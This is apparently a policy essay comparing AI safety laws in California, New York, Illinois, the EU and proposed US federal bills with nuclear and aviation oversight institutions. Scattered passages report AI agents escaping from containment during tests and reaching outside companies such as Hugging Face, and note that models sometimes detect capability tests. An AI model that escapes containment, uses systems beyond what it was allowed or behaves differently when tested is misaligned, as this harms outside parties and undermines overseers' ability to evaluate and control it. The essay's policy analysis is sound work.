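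These protections apply to disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate the problem. They do not cover disclosures to an outside evaluator such as METR, so the statute would give little help in a dispute like the one over the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026.

Earlier versions of SB 53 provided for more outside oversight. In July 2025, the committee added annual third-party audits, to start in 2030 so that the new AI auditing industry had time to grow. The bill also let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation and required companies to publish their assessments of risks from internal use. By September, lawmakers had removed the audits and the whistleblower protection for contractors. They had also replaced the power to update the definition with a duty to advise lawmakers,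 and companies only had to give the state confidential summaries of their internal-use assessments. The committee's staff changed its description of the bill from "light-touch" in July to "very light-touch" in September.

SB 53 provides for only one new body, a 14-member consortium to plan a public computing cluster. The consortium forms only if the Legislature funds it, and it dissolves when it delivers its report.

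### New York's office and Illinois's auditors

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed the amendments, which replaced the original text with one modeled on California's law. An earlier round of amendments had removed third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

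But New York also created a state office to oversee frontier developers, an idea California had given up. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, and large developers pay its costs. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with the office. The statement covers owners, addresses and contact details. Unlike a licensing law, the act gives the office no grounds to refuse a statement because a model is dangerous. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

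The office's power to write rules matters more. It can consider new reporting or publication requirements, such as what a developer must disclose after an incident and whether it must send its framework to the office. Starting in 2028, it can also recommend changes to any part of the act in its yearly report. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's authority over rules and enforcement as broad. But under the act, the office can only impose penalties connected with the disclosure statement and the levy, and the attorney general has to sue over anything else. The act doesn't mention inspections or orders to halt.

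An Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 requires developers to have annual independent audits. Dougherty (2026) reported that this requirement was the first in the country. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, although the developer may restrict note-taking or require the work to happen on its premises.

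The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements, which include following the developer's own framework. The auditor isn't asked to judge whether the framework is good, so a company that faithfully follows a bad one could pass. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have been given real power. Whether they have that power is a better question, and the auditor can't answer it from documents alone.

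Audits still have weaknesses. An auditor who is too critical may not be hired again the following year. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which barely cover the safety of frontier models, whereas SB 1047 would have had the state write binding rules. Illinois regulators will also normally see only a redacted copy of the report.

Both states require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, while California allows 15 days. But both copied California's definition of such an incident, which did not cover the escape of OpenAI's models, so all three laws share that flaw. Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three laws as a de facto national standard, which is convenient for companies that operate nationwide.

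### A stop rule and a fuller report in the EU

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to meet their mandatory duties under the Act. They can choose another way to comply, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called the safety and security chapter the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

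The chapter contains a stop rule, which the American laws lack. A company that signs the code must set measurable risk levels for its models and explain which levels it considers acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case tests underestimate a model or people get around its safeguards. If the risks are unacceptable, it can't go ahead, and may have to withdraw a model already on the market. The company still sets the limits and decides whether it has met them.

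The company must still defend that decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. By the time a model goes on the market, it must submit a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. The report is close to a safety case. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for many more. Officials can use these samples to check whether the company has interpreted its tests fairly, which they could not do from a summary alone.

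The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release. If it believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit most of the documentation up to 15 business days late, but must still submit its reasons for going ahead on time. Officials could therefore receive the test results three weeks after the public starts using the model.

The code's incident rule is wider than California's. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if nobody was hurt. It has two days if the model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. These provisions fill two of the gaps that the STPA of SB 53 found: the narrow definition of an incident and the lack of required updates.

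### Provisions that resemble safety theory

Several provisions look as though someone could have taken them from the theories of Perrow, the Berkeley group or Leveson.

| Provision | Where it appears | Closest idea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | California, Illinois, EU code | The sailor who can halt flights without fear of punishment |
| Incident reports to a public body | All four | Feedback to a higher controller in STAMP |
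| Clear responsibility for risk inside the company | EU code in detail; the states ask companies to describe their governance | Assigned responsibilities in a safety control structure |
| A healthy risk culture | EU code | Safety culture |
| Review of the framework after near misses | EU code | Preoccupation with failure |
| Attention to risks that spread quickly or set off others | EU code | Tight coupling |
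| A written case that the risks are acceptable | EU code | The safety case |

The measure on risk culture is the most obvious match. The code lists possible signs of a healthy culture, such as leaders who explain the framework to staff, incentives that don't reward excessive risk, and internal reports that lead to action. A company could meet some of these with a briefing and a poster, which is the kind of installed culture Silbey warned about. Others are harder to fake, because an anonymous survey can show whether employees feel able to raise concerns, and an outsider can count how often they use the reporting channels.

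The code divides responsibility for risk among four groups. A board committee oversees the whole process, and the executives who run research and products manage the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them and may not also run research or products. Internal auditors check that the process works. This fills a gap that Stelling and colleagues found in most company protocols. But the code doesn't give the risk officer a veto, so the other executives could still overrule that officer, as happens in Hendrycks and colleagues' story.

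The code's requirements for near misses are also limited. It defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. After a near miss, a company may have to reassess its framework or update its report on a model, but it doesn't have to report each one to the AI Office. Patterns among near misses may appear in a report on a later serious incident.

None of the four official texts names any of the three theories. SB 53's findings credit the governor's expert group and note that the largest developers already publish safety frameworks as "an industry best practice". New York's findings repeat the point about industry practice, and the Illinois act has no findings. The recitals of the EU's code cite the AI Act and the precautionary principle. Because the code's drafters named a principle they relied on, the omission of system safety is slightly stronger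 evidence that they did not rely on it than the same omission would be in an ordinary statute.

Some of the code's wording conflicts with Leveson's approach. A company must describe "the chain of events" behind a serious incident and provide "a root cause analysis", although she objects to both. It must also estimate the probability of each risk, which STPA does not require. The code's allocation of responsibilities looks more like the "three lines" model that banks use, in which business managers, risk staff and internal auditors each have their own role.

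In February 2025 Dobbe wrote that his critique of the International AI Safety Report might also serve as input to the last stages of drafting the code, and he devoted a section of the critique to the code. Yoshua Bengio, who led that report, also chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, so at least one drafter knew about system safety. One recital tells companies to consider the software around a model as well as the model itself, as Dobbe would want, but it also limits the chapter to models and excludes AI systems, which is roughly what he objected to. To show that he or anyone else changed the text, a researcher would need to find a change between drafts that followed such advice, or a drafter who remembers taking it.

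### How the laws are working

California's SB 53 has produced little public evidence so far. Singer and colleagues' *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report of November 2026, is mainly a guide to putting the law into practice. The report starts from the dilemma that lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. On its account, SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that later laws will need, so the law is a partial success if companies publish useful information, even if it does not yet prevent any accidents.

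They also identify basic questions that California still has to settle, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. They want the state to build its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The state will also need, they say, a response to AI systems that improve themselves by automating AI research. They call the law a critical first step and say that more should follow.

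The statute only partly achieves its aim of "trust but verify". Cal OES has no investigative powers, so it verifies mostly by reading what developers send. The attorney general can investigate before bringing a lawsuit, and a whistleblower may supply missing documents, but both are more likely after something has gone wrong. If the law is meant to generate evidence, its narrow definition of an incident is a serious flaw.

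Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

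The EU's rules may soon be tested for the first time. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had escaped from tests, how they contain and test their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. A sensible reason for this exclusion is that a company that could be investigated over anything its tests reveal has an incentive to test less, and these tests were meant to find dangerous abilities.

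However, the exclusion doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, and these agents reached real companies. It is debatable whether an accidental escape counts as real-world testing, since nobody intended to test the models there. The exclusion would also be harder to use for models already on the market at the time. The code covers a model's whole life, including development before release, but it is voluntary and can't extend the Act's reach. If the lawyers are right, the Commission's powers would not cover the stage at which the best-known AI incidents of 2026 happened.

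### Did only developer duties survive?

California's experience suggests that legislators keep an AI bill's duties on individual developers but drop the institutions it would create. The EU is the clearest counterexample. Its AI Office is a permanent body, part of the European Commission, with authority over all developers of the most capable models. The Commission can't issue licenses of the kind Altman proposed in 2023, but it can restrict or recall a model, which could have much the same effect as revoking a license.

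The AI Office can also learn things that no single company knows. It receives unredacted frameworks, model reports and incident reports from every company that follows the code, so it could notice the same flaw in several models. When those companies look for risks, they must take into account any relevant information the AI Office sends them. A warning about one developer's model could therefore reach the others, though the code does not oblige the AI Office to send one. California's law provides no such route. New York's office is a smaller counterexample, since it has its own funding and can write rules.

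There is still a good case that the EU follows the same pattern. The AI Office mostly supervises how each company manages its own risks. The company writes the framework, sets the acceptable level of risk and decides whether a model meets it. The code does not limit a model's size or how many hospitals and banks may depend on it, and it does not set up an independent accident investigator. The company that wants to build a technology also decides Perrow's question of whether anyone should build it at all. The Commission's powers over these models are only four months old, and they will do little to change what companies do if it never uses them.

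The first argument is stronger on whether institutions survived. A body that can demand evidence, examine a model and order its recall is a sector-wide institution, even if it has not yet finished a case. It would be more accurate to say that legislators in all four places let developers write their own safety plans, and that only the EU gave a regulator strong powers to challenge them. The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could show how effective those powers are. The Commission may be able to obtain the records of the failed tests and order changes to how the companies run them, neither of which Cal OES has the power to do.

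## Sector-wide safety institutions and the proposals to build them for AI

The EU's AI Office has not finished a case against a developer, so nobody can judge it by results yet. American nuclear power and aviation have had sector-wide safety institutions for decades. The record of those institutions shows what they can do that a company can't do for itself, and how they fail. Many of the people who called for AI regulators in 2026 pointed to one of these two industries.

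### Inspectors who work at the plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors and stations its own inspectors at each plant, normally at least two. It began the program in the late 1970s and extended it to every operating plant after Three Mile Island. These *resident inspectors* have an office on site. They sit in on meetings, watch tests and repairs, and read the plant's internal reports of problems. Federal rules give them the same immediate access as regular employees and forbid plant staff to spread word that an inspector has arrived. The NRC also limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant, usually to seven years, so that inspectors don't grow too close to the people they oversee.

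A resident inspector can see whether people follow the manuals, but this is only useful if the agency acts on the problems the inspector sees. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant whose 1977 incident had foreshadowed Three Mile Island, found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. A stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding in the pressure. The acid had been corroding the lid for years while resident inspectors were on the site.

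NRC staff had suspected cracks at plants of this type and drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of 2001, but then agreed to let it run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the cost to the owner had influenced the delay, and that the agency had in effect demanded proof of danger before it would close a plant. A safety case would instead require the company to show that its system is safe.

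### Plants that inspect one another

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island urged the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. In December 1979, nine months after the accident, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs an American power reactor belongs to it. INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team, which includes engineers from competing plants, spends about two weeks watching people work, and INPO grades the plant from 1 to 5. The chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting, and the industry's insurer takes the grades into account when it sets premiums. INPO also screens reports of unusual events from all the plants and sends out the important ones. Perrow had found that the regulator was not sorting reports in this way.

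Peer pressure has limits. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The NRC shut the plant down in 1987 after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's top management was at fault, and the two most senior executives soon left. Joseph Rees, who recounts the episode in *Hostages of Each Other*, his 1994 history of INPO, found that the institute's influence depended partly on the NRC's backing.

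Unplanned automatic shutdowns at a typical American reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO's share of this improvement is hard to determine, because the NRC tightened its rules in the same years and every unplanned shutdown costs the owner money. INPO also keeps its grades from the public, so outsiders can't check whether low grades predict trouble.

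Rees called nuclear plants hostages of each other because an accident at one could turn the public against all of them. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, thinks AI companies are in the same position and could regulate themselves as the nuclear industry did, although he calls government regulation essential too. It is plausible that AI companies share this risk, since the escape of OpenAI's models led Anthropic to check its own tests. But most electric utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by showing their weaknesses to a neighbor. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an engineer borrowed from a competitor might learn how to build a better model. Wheeler, in the Brookings Institution article *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, rejects relying on the industry alone. The Peach Bottom case supports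 his view, because INPO's criticism had little effect there until the regulator stepped in.

### A regulator, an investigator and a confidential channel

The United States assigns three aviation safety jobs to three separate bodies. Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1958, two years after a collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people. The FAA writes the rules, runs air traffic control, and certifies aircraft designs, factories, airlines and pilots.

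The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), created in 1967, investigates accidents. In 1974 Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, because an investigator may have to find the regulator at fault. The board publishes its findings and makes recommendations, to which the FAA must reply, but it can't write rules or fine anyone. By law, people suing for damages can't use the board's accident reports as evidence, so its investigators can look for causes without deciding who should pay.

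The confidential channel came out of one crash. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. (California's incident reporting law leaves a similar gap between AI developers.)

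The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, collects reports of such mistakes from pilots, controllers and others. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA removes the names and circulates warnings. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty, though not for crimes or accidents. The system has received more than two million reports.

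Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of an American passenger airliner killed more than one person. Better engines and cockpit warning systems are part of the reason, but the FAA made some of those systems compulsory, including one that sounds an alarm when a plane is about to hit the ground.

An army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. NTSB investigators searched existing records and found that, over a little more than three years, helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically 85 times. The FAA had the data and had not acted on it. The NTSB, which is separate from the FAA, exposed the regulator's part in the accident within weeks, though it had not prevented the collision.

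### The Boeing 737 MAX and delegated oversight

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it has long let some of the manufacturers' employees approve work on its behalf. Under rules it adopted in 2005, the manufacturer chooses and manages these employees. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated most of the certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

Boeing failed to explain to pilots the software that pushed the plane's nose down when a single sensor showed it too high. In an early safety assessment, the software could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights, Boeing raised this limit to 2.5 degrees, and important FAA officials did not learn of the change. In Leveson's terms, the regulator's process model was out of date, and the people who could have corrected it worked for Boeing. In a 2016 Boeing survey that congressional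 investigators obtained, 39 percent of the employees who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure.

The sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, and the plane crashed. The FAA estimated afterwards that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. An Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed in March 2019, bringing the deaths from the two crashes to 346.

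The FAA also delegated widely during the safest years in the industry's history, so delegation alone doesn't explain this failure. Delegation became dangerous when the delegates depended on Boeing for their careers and the FAA no longer knew enough to question the work they submitted. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each person a manufacturer appoints to do delegated work.

### A hazard scale and federal examiners

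Among the AI proposals of 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* comes closest to copying the nuclear system. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology six months to define hazard levels for models and the safeguards each level requires, working with the Energy Department's laboratories and with defense, intelligence and health agencies. The framework uses "hazard" more loosely than Leveson does. Federal examiners would work inside the companies building the most advanced models, with full access to the models and facilities, and would review safeguards during development.

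The proposal is explicitly modeled on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories, the biosafety levels used in laboratories, and the supervision of large banks and nuclear plants. Like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, it openly borrows practices from other fields but mentions none of the three safety theories.

An obvious objection is that nobody knows how to measure the hazard. The Energy Department can sort nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold, but an AI model has no equivalent quantity. Computing power is a crude substitute, and models sometimes detect tests of their capabilities. Brundage (2026) warns that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate.

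Partial measures are appearing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. According to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026), the scale considers the capability gained, the jailbreak's scope and how easy it is to deploy. It therefore grades weaknesses in the safeguards, not the model itself. A draft bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would define a frontier model by how well it performs dangerous tasks instead of by computing power, which would leave the problem of definition to whoever designs the tasks.

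A better reply is that inspection doesn't have to wait for a hazard scale. By 1975, when engineers published the first full estimate of the probability of a serious reactor accident, the US government had already licensed dozens of reactors. An examiner working at Anthropic could have checked whether a supposedly sealed test environment had a route to the internet without assigning the model a hazard level.

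Examiners also need the power to enforce their findings. The Federal Reserve's supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against Silicon Valley Bank when it collapsed in 2023, and the Fed's own review concluded that they had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems. Examiners under the framework would "identify and address" risks, but the framework gives no procedure for stopping a release when a company disagrees with them.

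Some of these proposals have support inside the industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) for a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen the public institutions that evaluate models before release. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in August, in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, that the White House's existing program for testing models' hacking abilities is voluntary.

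### The FRONTIER Act and its private verifiers

The main bill before Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four other members. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists its referral to two House committees, and the bill had gone no further by early September. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, had pushed for a committee session that month and, after the break-in at Hugging Face, wanted to add language on containing models.

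The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, something no American state does. The Under Secretary would also receive incident reports and license private *independent verification organizations*. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes how the verifiers would work:

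1. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years hires a licensed verifier.
2. The verifier can see the company's unredacted records at any time. It judges whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which means that the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk.
3. If the verifier decides that a catastrophe is imminent, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce.
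4. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only on a fresh finding. Violations can cost $10 million a day.

Perrow wanted the public to weigh a technology's benefits against the risk of catastrophe. Under the bill, a private firm would make that judgment, and its figures for the benefits would come largely from the company selling the model.

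Licensing is slow, and AI developers replace their models every few months. The bill partly addresses this by having the government license the verifiers instead of the models. Applicants would have to explain how their methods will keep up with the technology, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's license if its methods became obsolete. Models wouldn't have to wait for government approval, but someone at the Commerce Department would have to know when a method is obsolete. The bill is less flexible about which companies it covers. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power and spending but not lower them, so Congress would have to act if smaller models became dangerous. An agency could also license each company instead of each model, as the FAA does when it certifies an airline, and rely on resident examiners to track changes.

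The 737 MAX also raises the worry that the verifiers will come to depend on the companies. Fathom, an organization, supports the bill as a way to build a competitive marketplace of verifiers. In such a market, the least demanding verifier may attract the most clients. Credit rating agencies, which are paid by the issuers whose securities they rate, gave top ratings to many of the mortgage securities that failed in 2008.

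The drafters seem to have expected this. Verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding, and Congress's auditors would report on their independence every year. A verifier would lose its license if a model it verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless it had identified the flaw and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict, though it might also give them a reason to recommend too many fixes. Boeing's delegates were Boeing employees, so they had no comparable independence.

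The choice of the Commerce Department is harder to defend, because that department exists to promote American business. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Britain removed the same conflict from offshore oil regulation after Piper Alpha.

The FRONTIER Act would also override the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. In exchange, it offers a better definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, so developers would probably have to report an escape like the one in July. But *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill has no whistleblower protection. An employee could use the confidential channel to tell the Under Secretary about a danger and lose their job for it.

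### Who could order a halt

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a reactor, and the Federal Aviation Administration can ground a fleet. The 2026 proposals differ most over whether an AI regulator should have the same power to halt operations.

Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman from California, goes furthest. He wants a federal agency, like those for nuclear power and airplanes, to certify before a model's release that its developer can contain it and shut it down. Releasing a model without a certificate would carry criminal penalties. He also wants to require insurance for AI agents on the open internet, which is similar to Perrow's suggestion for propane trucks. Amodei would let the government block risky training, and would have companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would also give examiners time to finish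 their work.

Anthropic had been circulating a weaker bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), evaluators would need no license, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

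Requiring the government to go to court first protects a company from an official who panics or has a political motive. The FRONTIER Act instead lets the Secretary act first, and protects the company by making the Secretary bear the burden of justifying the order at a hearing. This suits a fast-moving danger better, but both arrangements allow action only once the danger is imminent. At Davis-Besse, the NRC had a lower threshold for acting, yet it asked for proof of danger and came close to waiting too long.

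Senators negotiating a separate measure in September discussed a legal *duty of care*, under which the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft also included a power to block models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). In a letter that month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and other groups asked senators for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits, but not for a licensing agency.

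David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term covers two fears. One is that large companies will welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by reserving its heaviest duties for companies that have spent $10 billion. The other is that companies will help write rules too weak to restrain them. Anthropic's draft gives some support to this second fear. Amodei's plan gives less, because it asks for more government power than the draft did. Both fears are reasons to keep the regulator separate from the industry and from the department that promotes it, and to let a third body investigate when the regulator fails, rather than reasons to have no regulator.

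### The missing investigator

None of the proposals spells out that third body.

| Job | Nuclear power and aviation | AI proposals of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set minimum standards | NRC, FAA | Hazard levels in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*; FRONTIER Act |
| Watch from inside | Resident inspectors | Federal examiners in the same framework; Amodei's evaluators; the FRONTIER Act's private verifiers |
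| Approve before use | NRC license, FAA certificate | Khanna's certificate |
| Order a halt | NRC, FAA | FRONTIER Act; Amodei's plan; Anthropic's draft, through a court |
| Collect reports across companies | INPO, NASA's reporting system | FRONTIER Act |
| Investigate independently | NTSB | None |

After the escapes of 2026, the public learned what had happened mainly from the companies whose models had escaped. An AI accident investigator would need the right to take logs and the staff to read them, and it would need to stay out of writing the rules. It would also need criteria for choosing which events to investigate, since there may be tens of thousands of minor ones. Two of the main objections to an AI regulator don't apply to an investigator, because it wouldn't need an agreed hazard scale or a licensing system.

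The reporting channels also differ from aviation's. Under the FRONTIER Act, reports go to the official who writes the rules. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from the Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, describes a second bill that would have developers report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. Pilots were unwilling to report their mistakes to the FAA, and AI researchers may also be unwilling to report to an agency that can fine their employer.

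### Do the comparisons mislead?

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should learn from nuclear plants. He wanted "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). He explained that AI companies "don't know how – but other people do" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its test systems and working more with outside testers.

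These are habits for individual companies to adopt, and redundant layers can still share a flaw. Nuclear operators acquired their habits partly because the NRC, INPO and the insurer all made carelessness expensive.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that comparing AI to nuclear weapons is misdirecting policy. She accepts that the comparison shows the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person, whether a president or a chief executive. But a nuclear weapon does its harm directly and is never released to the public, whereas a released AI model does its harm later, through the people who misuse it.

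This counts against treaties and emergency powers modeled on those for nuclear weapons more than against inspectorates modeled on those for nuclear power plants. Inspectors find out what a company does inside its facilities, which can be useful for technologies that have nothing else in common. The US Department of Agriculture, for example, keeps inspectors in meat plants. But Gibbons's point about release shows that inspectors at an AI developer could not see what happens once a model is in use at banks and hospitals, whereas a reactor stays where its inspectors are.

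Aviation is a closer comparison because airliners, like AI systems, are operated by people other than their makers. Lee (2026), in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, reports that Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, made this comparison in September. Teo noted that aviation standards cover how companies build and service aircraft and how others manage airports and airspace, and said that AI would need "similar set-ups" in time. For now, Singapore has a testing toolkit, a national institute that evaluates models, and guidance for businesses. These would help a regulator, but none is equivalent to an agency that can ground a plane.

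Teo also said that civil aviation would never have grown if passengers had not trusted it enough to fly. This commercial pressure is weaker for AI catastrophes, which can harm people who never chose to take the risk. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and people harmed by a weapon that a model helped to design may never have used the model.

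## Why protocols passed and institutions mostly did not

In American AI law, developers must write and follow safety protocols, but no regulator has much power to challenge those protocols. Seven explanations could account for this, and several could be true at once. They lead to different predictions about SB 1047, SB 53, the EU's AI Office, and the federal proposals of 2026.

No published study seems to compare these explanations directly. The closest is *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), which draws on interviews with people who worked on AI policy in North Carolina. It examines why the state had its agencies list the AI systems they use before it gave anyone a way to challenge those systems' decisions. The puzzle is similar, but it concerns a government's own software, not frontier developers.

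California lawmakers gave up SB 1047's most demanding duties along with the regulator. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that the 2025 law left out the earlier bill's requirement that developers be able to shut their models down, which critics had called technically infeasible. The law also omitted the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

An explanation is *documented* if someone involved gave it as a reason or a text shows its effect, and *inferred* if it only fits what happened.

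### Opposition and cost

Companies can largely predict the cost of writing a plan, but a regulator costs money every year and can keep asking them for more. Companies therefore fight the regulator harder, and legislators who need votes for a bill drop the regulator first. If this is right, opponents should have objected specifically to the regulator, and some should have softened their opposition once it was removed.

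Both happened with SB 1047. Calvin attributed the removal of the Frontier Model Division to unnamed stakeholders who were worried about overhead. Anthropic was one company that objected. It asked lawmakers to remove or change provisions outside the bill's "safety core", starting with broad enforcement before any harm had occurred. It had found the Division's prescriptive guidance too inflexible, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Pluribus News reported that after the August amendments, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs".

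The concession gained some support, but the same amendments cut the penalties, and it is unclear which change mattered more to Anthropic. The company still had concerns about the Government Operations Agency, which had taken over some of the Division's work. Anthropic objected more to binding rules enforced in advance than to the cost of a new office.

SB 53 created no new regulator, but trade groups still opposed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed two groups against the bill and three more that would oppose it unless lawmakers amended it. Anthropic was the first large AI company to support it, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

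Duties can attract as much opposition as agencies. In 2024 Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against both SB 1047 and a bill to outlaw discriminatory AI in areas such as housing and health care. KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* adds that OpenAI hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento that spring. The discrimination bill's author withdrew it after a committee narrowed it to employment. Companies seem to resist any duty or agency that could force them to change or delay a product. That would also explain the duties missing from SB 53.

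Another California law, AB 2013, fits this version. It requires developers to disclose information about their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces how the law emerged from a compromise between competing interests. The resulting law gives the public some information but does little to remedy any problems the disclosures reveal.

Industry influence can also start before there is a bill to oppose. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how companies shape AI policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting and 13 named advocacy. These figures show what experts worry about, not how often companies use these tactics or whether the tactics changed any of the four cases. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* catalogs similar tactics and looks for remedies in campaigns against the tobacco,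 drug and oil industries.

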